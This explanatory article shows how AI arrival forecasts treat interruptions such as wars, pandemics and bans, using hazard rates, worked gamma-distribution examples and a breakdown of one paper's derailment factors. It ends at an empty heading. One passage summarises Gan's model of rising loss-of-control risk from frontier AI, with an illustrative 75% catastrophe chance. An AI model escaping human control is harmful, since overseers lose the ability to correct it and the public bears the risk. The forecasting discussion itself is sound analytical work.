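# How AI timeline models represent interruptions: derailment hazards, random delays and the chance of no arrival

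## What a timeline model outputs and where interruptions enter

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Many forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which often means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Others choose a narrower milestone, such as a system so good at programming that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Arrival means the moment the first system reaches the chosen level.

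AI timeline forecasts come from surveys of researchers, prediction platforms and models that project trends in computing power or measured ability. The arrival date depends on technical progress and also on outside events, or interruptions. A war, a pandemic, a government ban or an agreed pause could postpone arrival, and a bad enough event could prevent it for good. An interruption after which arrival never happens is a derailment. Forecasters can model interruptions in four ways, which can give different dates even when the forecasters agree on how likely an interruption is.

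### Reading a timeline

A timeline model produces a probability distribution, which spreads the chance of arrival over many possible dates. The cumulative probability for a date is the chance that arrival has happened by then. The median is the date by which this chance reaches 50%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which it reaches 10% and 90%.

A review by the research institute Epoch AI, with figures from around 2022, gives ten forecasts both as probabilities by certain years and as percentile dates. One is Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" model, which draws on the amount of computation in living brains and in evolution. It gave probabilities of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The same forecast has a 10th percentile of 2031, a median of 2052 and a 90th percentile after 2100.

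No single year can summarize a distribution like this. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord discusses when Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI early, forecasts a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, his 10th percentile 2027 and his 90th some time after 2050. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo had just said "four years", most listeners would have heard something like "between three and five" and missed the 10% chance he gave to a wait of more than 25 years.

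The average date is an even worse summary, partly because very late dates pull it upward. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked several groups of experts for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and allowed answers as late as the year 5000. The median answer was 2040, but the average was 2081. As the forum post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* explains, the average is also infinite or undefined if a forecaster gives any probability to arrival never happening. The median still exists as long as the chance of eventual arrival is at least 50%.

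### Survival and hazard

Some notation makes it possible to say exactly where an interruption enters. Let t be the number of years from the date of the forecast, and F(t) the cumulative probability of arrival by then. The survival function is what remains:

S(t) = 1 − F(t)

This is the chance that arrival has not happened by year t. (The name comes from medical statistics, where the event is often a death.) The density f(t) is the slope of F, or the speed at which probability builds up around year t. Dividing the density by the survival function gives the hazard rate:

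h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The density f and the hazard rate h are easy to confuse because both are rates per year. The density measures how likely arrival around year t is as judged from today, while the hazard rate measures how likely it is given that it has not happened by year t.

Each of these functions determines the others. Going from F to h takes a subtraction, a slope and a division. To go back, note that S falls at exactly the speed at which F rises, so h(t) is the proportional speed at which S shrinks. Adding up the hazard from now until year t, and writing exp for the exponential function, gives

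S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

and F(t) is one minus that. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, for instance, the hazards over ten years add up to 1, S(10) is exp(−1), or 37%, and the chance of arrival within ten years is 63%.

Some forecasters start from the hazard and derive the dates from it. In Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson estimates the chance that the next "trial" at building AGI succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, a 2025 economics paper, likewise treats each month as a possible date for a breakthrough. As months pass without one, the households in its model shift the probability they had placed on those months to the remaining possibilities.

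### The shared example

Take as a shared example a gamma distribution with shape 2 and a mean of 10 years:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−0.2t)(1 + 0.2t)

It can be pictured as two breakthroughs that must happen one after the other, each with a constant 20% yearly hazard and so an average wait of five years. The median total wait is 8.4 years, with a 10th percentile of 2.7 and a 90th percentile of 19.4. The density is 0.04t·exp(−0.2t), which peaks at year 5, and dividing it by S(t) gives a hazard of 0.04t/(1 + 0.2t).

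| Years from forecast | Arrival by then, F | No arrival yet, S | Density per year, f | Hazard per year, h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 74% | 7.4% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 59% | 41% | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 91% | 9% | 1.5% | 16.0% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. Seen from today, arrival around year 20 is unlikely, mostly because it will probably have happened already. But if it hasn't happened by year 20, the hazard is higher than in any earlier year and still rising towards 20%, because by then the first breakthrough has very probably happened and only the second is missing. For the same reason, the median remaining wait falls from 8.4 years at the start to 4.9 more years after ten years without arrival.

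Epoch AI fitted gamma curves to fill in probabilities that forecasters had not supplied, and AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, used one for its 2022 survey, according to an answer in the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family*. The gamma family is chosen for convenience, and fitting it can attribute probabilities to a forecaster that they never stated. Holden Karnofsky had given roughly 50% by 2060, two-thirds by 2100 and "more than a 10% chance" by 2036. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the 2060 and 2100 figures and got 24% by 2030. It warned that such curves would miss important parts of what people believed.

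### The hazard of arrival and the hazard of derailment

So far, "hazard" has meant only the rate at which the awaited event happens, without implying danger. A model with interruptions may also need a derailment hazard, which is the chance per year that some event makes arrival impossible, given that neither arrival nor derailment has happened yet. Both hazards are percentages per year, so a figure such as "2% a year" is ambiguous unless the forecaster says which one it is. Raising the arrival hazard brings the arrival date forward, while raising the derailment hazard makes it less likely that arrival ever happens.

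Medical statisticians call this structure competing risks when a patient can die of more than one cause. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes a patient who begins in one state and can leave it for either of two final states, with a separate hazard for each. For AI, the starting state is "not yet" and the final states are arrival and derailment. The two hazards add up to the total rate of leaving the starting state, as *Predictors of competing mortality to invasive breast cancer incidence* sets out for cancer and other causes of death. Suppose we add a steady derailment hazard of 2% a year to the shared example. At year 10, the world leaves "not yet" at a rate of 15.3% a year, and if it leaves at that moment, there is an 87% chance that the cause is arrival. At year 1, when the arrival hazard is only 3.3% a year, that chance is 63%.

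Adding derailment also changes what the other probabilities mean. In a model without it, 1 − F(20) is the chance that people are still waiting in year 20. In a model with it, 1 − F(20) also includes the chance that derailment has already ruled out arrival permanently. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* makes a similar point about patients, who may have escaped the disease under study because they died of something else first.

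### Why the baseline usually leaves interruptions out

The baseline distribution is the distribution of the arrival date if no interruption occurs. Many published timelines are baselines. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but also gave them a box marked "never". Respondents who followed the instructions and ticked that box were expressing doubt about the technology, and the survey did not record how likely anyone thought a war or a collapse of research was. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply disruption. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) largely assume that current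 trends in investment and improvement will persist. They say that a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation could end those trends, but they do not develop that scenario.

There are decent reasons for this. Trends in computing power or coding ability contain little information about the chance of a war or a treaty, so a forecaster who includes such events is combining an estimate based on some data with a guess about politics. Leaving them out also lets readers add their own view of the politics. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, announced in its August 2026 update that its forecasts would now be conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". The group considered this more informative than trying to account for various levels of slowdown. It also admitted that its earlier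 position had been unclear, because its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming none.

Correcting for a model's overconfidence is separate from allowing for the chance that someone slows the work down. In the same update, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% for reasons that included rough input data, possible technical bottlenecks and unknown unknowns. The lower figures still assume that nobody slows the work down, so estimating the actual chance of arrival requires a further adjustment.

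That adjustment is simplest if interruptions occur independently of technical progress. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* makes the same point about causes of death, which must be independent for a curve computed from one cause's hazard alone to describe a hypothetical world in which nobody dies of anything else. An earthquake that destroys chip factories is probably independent of technical progress, but a ban that governments adopt because AGI looks close is not, since it is most likely in worlds where AGI was about to arrive.

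### Four ways of putting interruptions in

- A yearly chance of derailment: in each year before arrival, the forecaster allows some probability that an event rules arrival out for good.
- A random delay: the forecaster takes an arrival date from the baseline and adds the time lost to interruptions, which may be zero.
- A never-share: the forecaster reserves a fixed part of the total probability for arrival not happening at any date, and spreads the rest over dates in the proportions of the baseline.
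- Mass beyond the horizon: the forecaster gives probabilities only up to some last date, the forecast horizon, and leaves the remainder without a date, so that it may mean "later", "never" or both.

The choice affects the median arrival time. Suppose two forecasters both use the shared example as their baseline and put the total chance of derailment at 20%. One uses a never-share, which multiplies every cumulative probability by 0.8, and her median moves from 8.4 years to 10.6. The other uses a constant derailment hazard of about 2.4% a year, which also totals 20% over the whole future, and his median is 9.5. The medians differ because the yearly hazard prevents a smaller share of early arrivals than late ones, whereas the never-share removes a fifth of arrivals at every date. By year 5 his chance of arrival is 25% and hers is 21%, though both curves level off at 80%.

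Another forecaster might use "a 20% chance of disruption" to mean a 20% chance of a two-year delay. With the same baseline, the median would then be 8.8 years, and eventual arrival would still be certain.

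## A yearly chance of permanent derailment

Suppose a forecaster keeps the baseline distribution and adds a derailment hazard of 2% a year. The outcome then depends on whether arrival or derailment happens first. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes a similar comparison between the dates of an invasion and of powerful AI, though its author expects a war to slow AI down rather than end it.

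*Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) explains how medical statisticians calculate probabilities when there are competing risks. The same method works for AI timelines, because a permanent derailment in year 12 rules out AI arriving in year 30, whatever probability the baseline gave to that date.

### The formula

Write λ(t) for the derailment hazard in year t, and Λ(t) for the total that has accumulated by then:

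Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du

The chance that no derailing event has happened by year t is exp(−Λ(t)), for the same reason that the survival function is the exponential of minus the accumulated arrival hazard. At a constant 2% a year, Λ(10) is 0.2, so the chance of ten years without a derailing event is exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

For AI to arrive in a short interval ds around year s, it must not have arrived already, which has probability S(s). Nothing may have derailed progress, which has probability exp(−Λ(s)). Then it must actually arrive, which has probability h(s) ds. If derailment is independent of technical progress, these probabilities multiply. Since h(s)S(s) is just the baseline density f(s), adding up all the dates to year t gives

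P(arrival by t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) exp(−Λ(s)) ds

The model multiplies the baseline probability of each arrival date by the chance that no derailment has happened before then. Adding up these probabilities over time gives what statisticians call a cumulative incidence function. Austin and colleagues point out that this function need not approach 100% even after a very long time. Its final level is the probability that arrival ever happens. *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) explains that a function that levels off below 100% is not a proper probability distribution.

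With a constant rate λ, the eventual chance of arrival is the average of exp(−λT) over all the baseline arrival dates T:

P(arrival ever) = E[exp(−λT)]

Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, derive the same expression for a task that random catastrophes interrupt. Each catastrophe destroys all progress and the task starts again, so the expression gives the chance that any one attempt succeeds, whereas a world that can derail permanently has only one attempt.

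The independence assumption is hard to check. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains that nobody can observe when a patient who died of one cause would have died of another, so the data cannot show whether the two dates are related. Austin and colleagues think independent risks are probably rather rare in medicine. A ban prompted by the approach of AGI would mostly prevent early arrivals, which the formula treats as the least likely to be derailed, so the formula would overstate the chance of arrival in the near term.

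### The shared example at 2% a year

In the shared example, AI needs two breakthroughs in a row, each with a 20% yearly hazard. If we add a derailment hazard of 2%, the world leaves each stage at a total rate of 22% a year, and the breakthrough comes before the derailment with probability 20/22, or 10/11. Both breakthroughs must win their race, so the eventual chance of arrival is (10/11)², or 82.6%. For a given date and any constant λ, the integral gives

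P(arrival by t) = (0.2/(0.2 + λ))² × [1 − exp(−(0.2 + λ)t)(1 + (0.2 + λ)t)]

| Years from forecast | Arrival by then in the baseline | Arrival by then with derailment at 2% | Derailed before arrival | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 25% | 9% | 67% |
| 10 | 59% | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| 20 | 91% | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Eventually | 100% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

(The last three columns may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

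The median rises from 8.4 years to 9.3. The 90th percentile, which was 19.4 years, no longer exists because the chance of arrival never reaches 90%. In this example, any derailment hazard above about 1.1% a year removes the 90th percentile, but the median still exists unless the hazard exceeds 8.3%.

The chance that AI has not arrived by year 20 is 23%, and derailment accounts for about three quarters of that. *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* recommends that medical researchers report results for the competing risks as well as for the event they are studying. Timeline forecasters who use a derailment hazard could do the same by publishing all three columns.

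### Counting derailments that come too late

The probability of arrival by year t, allowing for derailment, is higher than F(t)exp(−λt), the baseline probability of arrival by year t multiplied by the chance of no derailing event by then. At year 10 this product is 49%, but the correct probability is 53%. At year 20 it is 61%, but the correct probability is 77%.

The shortcut is wrong because it lets a derailing event cancel an arrival that has already happened. If AI arrives in year 6 and a war breaks out in year 15, AI has still arrived by year 20. The correct formula counts the risk of derailment only up to the arrival date s, whereas the shortcut counts it up to the reporting date t. The error is also visible in the shortcut's results, which peak at 61% around year 19 and then fall to 45% by year 40. A cumulative probability can't fall, since any AI that has arrived by year 19 has also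 arrived by year 40.

A hazard of 2% a year gives an 86% chance of at least one derailing event over a century. In the shared example, only 17% of futures derail before AI arrives, because in most futures AI comes decades before the event that would have prevented it. It is easy to make the same mistake in conversation and conclude from the 86% figure that AI has little chance of arriving this century.

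Leaving derailment out causes the opposite error. Austin and colleagues estimated the five-year chance of dying from cardiovascular causes for patients in Ontario who had been hospitalized with heart failure. Their estimate was 43.0% when they treated patients who died of other causes as if they had dropped out of the study, but 36.8% when they accounted for the fact that those patients could no longer die of cardiovascular causes. The probabilities in a baseline timeline are too high for the same reason if readers take them as the actual chance of arrival.

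The size of this error depends on the order of events as well as their number. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) gives the example of 100 patients over six years, of whom 30 relapse and 40 die without relapsing. The actual frequency of relapse is 30% whatever the order. If all the deaths come first, the 30 relapses happen among the 60 remaining patients, and the method that ignores deaths gives 50%. If all the relapses come first, the same method correctly gives 30%. Deaths after the last relapse don't affect the estimate, and neither do derailments after arrival.

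### Why AI arrives earlier in the futures where it arrives

Adding a derailment hazard raises the median arrival time from 8.4 years to 9.3. But among the futures in which AI arrives, the average arrival time falls from 10 years to 9.1.

Suppose AI is due in year 5 in 1,000 possible futures and in year 20 in another 1,000. At a derailment rate of 2% a year, about 905 of the early group reach their date but only 670 of the late group do, because the late group is exposed to the risk for four times as long. The average due date is year 12.5 across all 2,000 futures and year 11.4 across the 1,575 or so that succeed. The average is earlier because derailment removes more of the late arrivals than the early ones, not because it makes AI come sooner in any future.

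In the shared example, the arrival dates that remain follow a gamma distribution with the same shape but a rate of 22% a year instead of 20%. Their mean is 2/0.22, or 9.1 years, their median is 7.6 years, and their 90th percentile is 17.7 years.

Biologists know this effect from the study of "mortal searchers", such as proteins that drift from a cell's membrane towards its nucleus and may become inactive on the way. *Slowest first passage times, redundancy, and menopause timing* (2022) shows that a constant rate of inactivation filters out slow searchers. If the chance that an immortal searcher is still looking eventually shrinks at a constant rate, then among mortal searchers that succeed, that chance eventually shrinks at the sum of this rate and the inactivation rate. The effect can be large when the tail is very long. For example, a particle that wanders at random along an endless line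 takes infinitely long, on average, to reach a given point. *Search and escape of mortal random walkers* (2024) notes that if particles may die on the way, the average time for those that reach the point is finite. Even a modest derailment hazard would likewise remove most of the tail from a timeline with a small chance of arrival centuries from now.

A small hazard makes the mean arrival date earlier by roughly the hazard times the variance of the baseline. The shared example has a variance of 50, so the rule gives a shift of one year, close to the exact 0.9. If the arrival date were certain, the mean would not shift, because there would be no late arrivals for derailment to remove.

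The wording of a forecasting question therefore matters. Someone who accepts the shared example with a 2% derailment hazard should answer "9.3 years" when asked how long it will be until there is a 50% chance that AI has arrived, but "7.6 years" when asked for the median arrival time assuming that AI arrives at some point.

### The same hazard on a shorter or longer baseline

The overall chance of derailment depends on both the yearly hazard and the number of years it applies. The following table gives the eventual chance of arrival for baselines with the same gamma shape but different means.

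| Derailment hazard | Mean 4 years | Mean 10 years | Mean 20 years | Mean 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 98% | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| 2% a year | 92% | 83% | 69% | 51% |
| 5% a year | 83% | 64% | 44% | 25% |

Every row shows 83% because only the product of the hazard and the mean matters here. A hazard of 0.5% over a 40-year baseline reduces the chance of arrival as much as 5% over a 4-year one. For any baseline, exp(−λ × mean) gives a quick estimate of that chance. The estimate is 82% for the shared example, and it is never too high, because spreading the arrival dates around the same mean can only raise the average of exp(−λT).

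Two people can therefore agree about the risk of wars and pandemics and still disagree about whether AI will ever arrive. If the chance of derailment is 2% a year, someone with a 4-year baseline will treat it as a minor correction, while someone with a 40-year baseline will give derailment almost even odds. The shift towards earlier dates is also much bigger for the second person, whose average arrival time among futures with AI falls from 40 years to 29.

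It also means that forecasters should change their estimate of the overall chance of derailment when their technical forecast changes. If new results cut the baseline mean from 20 years to 10, the overall chance of derailment drops from 31% to 17%, even though the yearly chance stays at 2%.

### Hazards that change over time

The hazard can vary over time, because the formula lets Λ(s) accumulate at any speed. Suppose the only danger is a five-year period of international tension, with a derailment hazard of 4% a year. If AI never arrived, such a period would have an 18% chance of derailing progress whenever it occurred. In the shared example, the eventual chance of arrival is 84% if the period starts now. It is 95% if the period starts ten years from now, because there is a 59% chance that AI will have arrived by then.

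The derailment hazard may also depend on how advanced AI is. Governments have little reason to ban less capable systems or fight over them, and later systems may be dangerous in themselves. A forecaster could model this in the shared example by setting the hazard to zero before the first breakthrough and to 4% a year between the first and the second. The hazard is then twice as high but applies for, on average, half of the waiting time, so the results are almost the same as with a constant 2%. The chance of eventual arrival is 83.3% instead of 82.6%, and the chance of arrival by year 10 is 53% in both cases.

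The first breakthrough raises the chance of eventual arrival in one model but not in the other. With a constant 2% hazard, the chance rises from 82.6% to 90.9% because half the path to AGI is complete. With the hazard that starts at the first breakthrough, it stays at 83.3% because all of the danger is still to come. A forecaster who expects trouble mainly in the last stage before AGI should therefore be less reassured by rapid progress than one who assumes a constant rate.

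Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a more detailed model of a hazard that rises with capability. The danger in it is a loss of control over AI, which is not an outside interruption, but the mathematics carries over. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With C for capability, C′ for the speed at which it grows and K for the stock of safety knowledge, the monthly hazard has the form

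λ = [a(C) + b(C) × C′] × exp(−K)

The term a(C) is the danger of having systems of a given capability in use, and it accumulates over time. The term b(C) × C′ is the danger of moving to stronger systems, and it accumulates as capability increases. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers.

Gan uses a worked example by the AI Futures Project in which a full-speed period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months, which gives an average hazard of about 2% a month for the first 15 months and 35% a month for the last three. A constant rate would describe such a period poorly.

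Whether late arrivals are still riskier depends on where most of the danger comes from. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that slower development adds months of danger from the systems in use but doesn't change the danger from each step forward. If all the danger came from the steps, and safety knowledge stayed the same, every future would face the same total risk on the way to AGI. Derailment would then remove the same proportion of early and late arrivals, as a never-share does.

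Safety research can reverse the usual pattern, in which a later arrival means more exposure to derailment. In Gan's main scenario, three companies racing each other get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that stretched it to 69 months, the chance would fall to about 4%, because safety knowledge would have much longer to build up. These figures are illustrative and rest on an assumed productivity of safety research that nobody has measured. But they show that the usual pattern depends on the hazard being tied to the calendar, as an asteroid or a natural pandemic would be, and may not hold for a hazard tied to AI itself.

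### Adding several hazards

Most forecasters who worry about derailment consider more than one cause. Hazards for separate causes add up, as *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings* (2025) sets out for medical data. If war contributes 1% a year, pandemics 0.6% and a permanent ban 0.4%, the total hazard is 2% a year. The 17.4% chance of derailment in the shared example divides in the same proportions, with 8.7 percentage points for war, 5.2 for pandemics and 3.5 for a ban.

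Eliminating the risk of war would lower the total derailment risk to 1% a year and raise the eventual chance of arrival to 90.7%. This gain of 8.1 points is smaller than the 8.7 points attributed to war because, in some futures without a war, a pandemic or a ban derails progress later.

Probabilities over a longer period can't be added the way hazards can. If each of three independent causes has a 30% chance of striking within 20 years, the chance that at least one does is 66%, not the 90% that adding them would give. A probability p over n years corresponds to a constant yearly hazard of −ln(1 − p)/n, so 30% over 20 years is 1.8% a year. A forecaster can then add the hazards for different causes, as long as each derailment counts only once. Including "bans after a war" under both war and bans would count some of the risk twice.

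### When nobody knows the rate

So far the derailment hazard has been a known number, but nobody knows the true rate at which civilisation loses the ability to build AI. Using the average of the plausible rates gives too low a chance of arrival.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0% or 4% a year. AI is certain to arrive eventually in the first case and has a 69.4% chance of arriving in the second. The average is 84.7%, compared with 82.6% for a known hazard of 2%. The average is higher because exp(−λT) falls by less and less as λ grows, so lowering the hazard from 2% to 0% adds more to the chance of arrival than raising it from 2% to 4% takes away.

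We can also see this by following the forecaster through time, because an uncertain constant hazard acts like a known hazard that declines. Ten years with neither AI nor a derailment are evidence for the lower hazard, so the probability of the 4% case falls from 50% to 40%, and the expected hazard falls from 2% to 1.6% a year. After 20 such years, the expected hazard is 1.2% a year.

Uncertainty about the hazard hardly matters when the baseline is short. By year 10 in the shared example, the chance of arrival is 54% with the uncertain hazard and 53% with the known one. But with a baseline mean of 40 years, the eventual chance is 65% with the uncertain hazard and 51% with the known one. A forecaster with a baseline this long who reports only an average hazard leaves out information that changes the eventual chance by 14 points.

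The uncertainty is large because history contains few relevant events, and often none. For example, there has been no nuclear war in the roughly 80 years since 1945. The best-fitting hazard for a record of zero events is zero, which hardly anyone would accept. A common upper limit is the hazard at which a period that long with no events would have had only a 5% chance. This is about 3 divided by the number of years, or 3.7% a year for 80 years. If every nuclear war permanently prevented AI, the record would be compatible with an eventual chance of arrival anywhere from 71% to almost 100% in the shared example.

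To get a single figure, a forecaster has to assume how plausible each hazard was before looking at the record. If all hazards seemed equally plausible, 80 quiet years lead to an average hazard of 1.25% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, gives more weight to low hazards and leads to 0.6%. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about the hazard gives an eventual chance of arrival of about 89% with equal weights and 94% with the Jeffreys prior. Both use the same record, so the five-point gap comes entirely from the starting assumption.

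The absence of past catastrophes is also weaker evidence than it seems that the worst ones are unlikely. If a past catastrophe had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to write a forecast, so anyone who counts such catastrophes will find none. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.

Even where there are past events to count, they are usually not derailments. There have been two world wars since 1900, which suggests a hazard of about 1.6% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 5.7%. But neither war permanently ended technical progress. To get a derailment hazard, the forecaster must multiply the hazard of a world war by the chance that such a war would permanently rule out AI. If that chance is one in ten, the derailment hazard is 0.16% a year and the eventual chance of arrival in the shared example is 98%, compared with 86% if every such war would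 rule out AI. Forecasters can use the historical record to estimate how often wars break out, but it provides very little evidence about how likely the next one is to rule out AI.

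## Derailment as one probability factor for a fixed date

If a contest asks whether AGI will arrive by 2043, a forecaster can estimate the chance of arrival by then without interruptions and multiply it by the chance that no interruption pushes arrival past that date. This method doesn't require a hazard for every year.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and is already deployed at scale by companies. They list ten things that must happen by 2043, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities. The result is 0.4%, compared with the contest judges' initial estimates of between about 10% and 45%.

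Half of the ten factors concern "derailment", which in this paper means any interruption that makes AGI miss the deadline. A war that moved arrival from 2041 to 2044 would count, although it would only be a delay.

### The five interruption factors

The first five factors are technical: suitable algorithms, a way for AI to learn faster than people do, low running costs, cheap robots, and enough chips and electricity. Together they give a 1.1% chance of arrival by 2043 if nothing interrupts progress. The interruption factors reduce this to 0.4%.

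| Interruption | Chance of the event by 2043 | Chance that it makes AGI miss 2043 | Factor for 2043 | Factor for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans slow progress on purpose | no separate figure | no separate figure | 70% | 90% |
| Early AGIs cause a delay | no separate figure | no separate figure | 90% | 95% |
| War | 40% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | see below | see below | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression | 10% | 50% | 95% | 98% |
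| All five together | | | 38% | 72% |

The factors for deliberate slowdowns are guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the economic benefits will probably keep AI development going, but they mention technologies that societies have held back, such as human cloning and, in the United States between 2013 and 2017, consumer genetic testing. A similar four-year delay in AI could be enough to miss a tight deadline. They also consider the possibility that an early AGI, still too expensive to replace most workers, warns people against further development.

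The pandemic factor combines a 95% chance that no natural pandemic delays AI past the deadline with a 95% chance that no engineered one does. For a natural pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu, the authors use a yearly risk of about 1%, or 18% over 20 years. Their 5% chance of missing the deadline implies that a little over a quarter of such pandemics would cause a long enough delay. For engineered pandemics, they start from expert forecasts of 2% to 6%. They consider halving these because some pandemics would come too late to matter, and doubling them because AI could help people design pathogens, before settling on 5%.

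The paper counts one depression in about 200 years of US history, the Great Depression, that clearly slowed technology. After it began, patent applications fell by over 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such event in 200 years suggests a risk of about 10% over 20 years, and the paper assumes half of all depressions would make AGI miss the deadline.

### Taking the war factor apart

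The paper estimates a 40% chance of a severe war before the deadline and about a 75% chance that such a war would delay arrival past it. The factor for avoiding derailment by war is therefore 1 − 0.40 × 0.75, or 70%.

They base the 40% on other people's forecasts, many of which cover shorter periods, and extend these by assuming that the risk stays the same from year to year. For example, six superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. The chance of avoiding such a conflict is then 86% over five years and 0.86³, or 64%, over fifteen, so the 15-year risk is 36%.

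Extending a forecast like this also magnifies any error in it. In three yearly polls, 6%, 11% and 7% of international relations experts predicted military conflict over Taiwan within a year. In one calculation, the paper treats the average of about 8% as a yearly risk, which gives 71% over 15 years. But the share of experts who expect a war isn't the same as the probability of one. A constant yearly risk would also miss any danger concentrated around 2027, the date by which Xi Jinping has told China's military to be ready to take Taiwan.

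The authors lean towards the lower forecasts, with perhaps a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then raise the total to 40% because progress towards AGI may itself provoke a war. A government that sees a rival close to AGI might fear for its exports and its military position, and have only a short time to act. This allowance for AI adds somewhere between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on how much the two risks overlap. Without it, the chance of at least one war would be 37% if the risks were independent, or 30% if every global war began over Taiwan.

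The 75% estimate is based largely on the chip industry. In 2019, 92% of the most advanced chip manufacturing was in Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that even a bloodless invasion would stop most of this production, because the factories depend on imported parts, chemicals and software. They also argue that moving production elsewhere would take years. In the remaining 25% of cases, the fighting is limited or starts when AGI is almost finished.

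### The general form

The authors' calculation for war works for any interruption:

factor = 1 − P(event) × P(delay exceeds the slack, given the event)

The slack is the time between the date AI would otherwise have arrived and the deadline. If AI is due three years before the deadline, it will still arrive in time after a two-year delay, but not after a four-year delay. P(event) includes only events that happen before AI arrives.

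The second probability depends as much on how long before 2043 AGI would otherwise arrive as on the war itself. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" argues that AGI by 2043 is so difficult that, if it did arrive in time, it would most likely do so in the last five years, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. The paper advises readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years to use much lower probabilities of derailment.

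Suppose that a war always delays arrival by four years, and that without a war, arrival is equally likely at any time in the last five years of a 20-year period. A war would then push 80% of the possible arrival dates past the end of the period. If the risk of war builds up at a constant rate to 40% over the 20 years, the chance that a war comes before an arrival in that 80% is about 37%. The factor is 1 − 0.37 × 0.80, or about 70%, which matches the paper's figure.

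Now suppose arrival is equally likely at any time in the 20 years, while the risk of war and the length of the delay stay the same. The four-year delay then exceeds the slack for only 20% of possible arrival dates, so the factor rises to 93%.

### From one date to a curve

A factor estimated for 2043 applies only to that date. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders repeat their calculation for 2100, the five interruption factors together rise from 38% to 72%, and the chance of arrival rises to 41%. They explain that a war could delay AGI by decades and still leave time for it to arrive before 2100. At a constant rate, a 40% risk of severe war over 20 years would become 86% by 2100. Their 90% war factor for 2100 would then mean that only about 12% of severe wars delay arrival past that year.

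The method doesn't give a probability for any date between 2043 and 2100 unless the forecaster re-estimates every factor. When a reader asked about 2053, one of the authors guessed 3% "without much thought".

To draw a whole curve, a forecaster needs the baseline distribution of arrival dates, the timing of interruptions and the length of the delays they cause. Let T be the baseline arrival date, U the date of the interruption and L the delay. For any deadline D,

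P(arrival by D) = F(D) − P(U < T ≤ D < T + L)

The last term is the chance that AI was due by the deadline but an earlier interruption delays it until after that date. Dividing the result by F(D) gives the correct factor for that deadline.

The following table does this for the shared example. It uses the same risk of war (40% over 20 years, or about 2.6% a year) and assumes a four-year delay if at least one war happens before arrival. The last column shows the factor if war instead prevented arrival permanently.

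| Years to the deadline | Arrival by then in the baseline | Arrival by then with possible four-year delay | Factor for a four-year delay | Factor for permanent derailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 24% | 93% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 55% | 92% | 87% |
| 20 | 91% | 88% | 97% | 81% |
| 40 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 79% |

If the deadline is five years away, a war that delays AI by four years lowers the chance of meeting it almost as much as a war that prevents AI forever, because almost any AI that a war interrupts will miss the deadline. For later deadlines, the factor for a delay approaches 100%, while the factor for permanent derailment keeps falling. Someone who gives a factor for only one early date has therefore said very little about whether the interruption is permanent.

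Multiplying every point on the baseline curve by the authors' 70% would be a mistake, because it would turn a delay of a few years into a 30% chance of no arrival.

### Dependence between the interruptions

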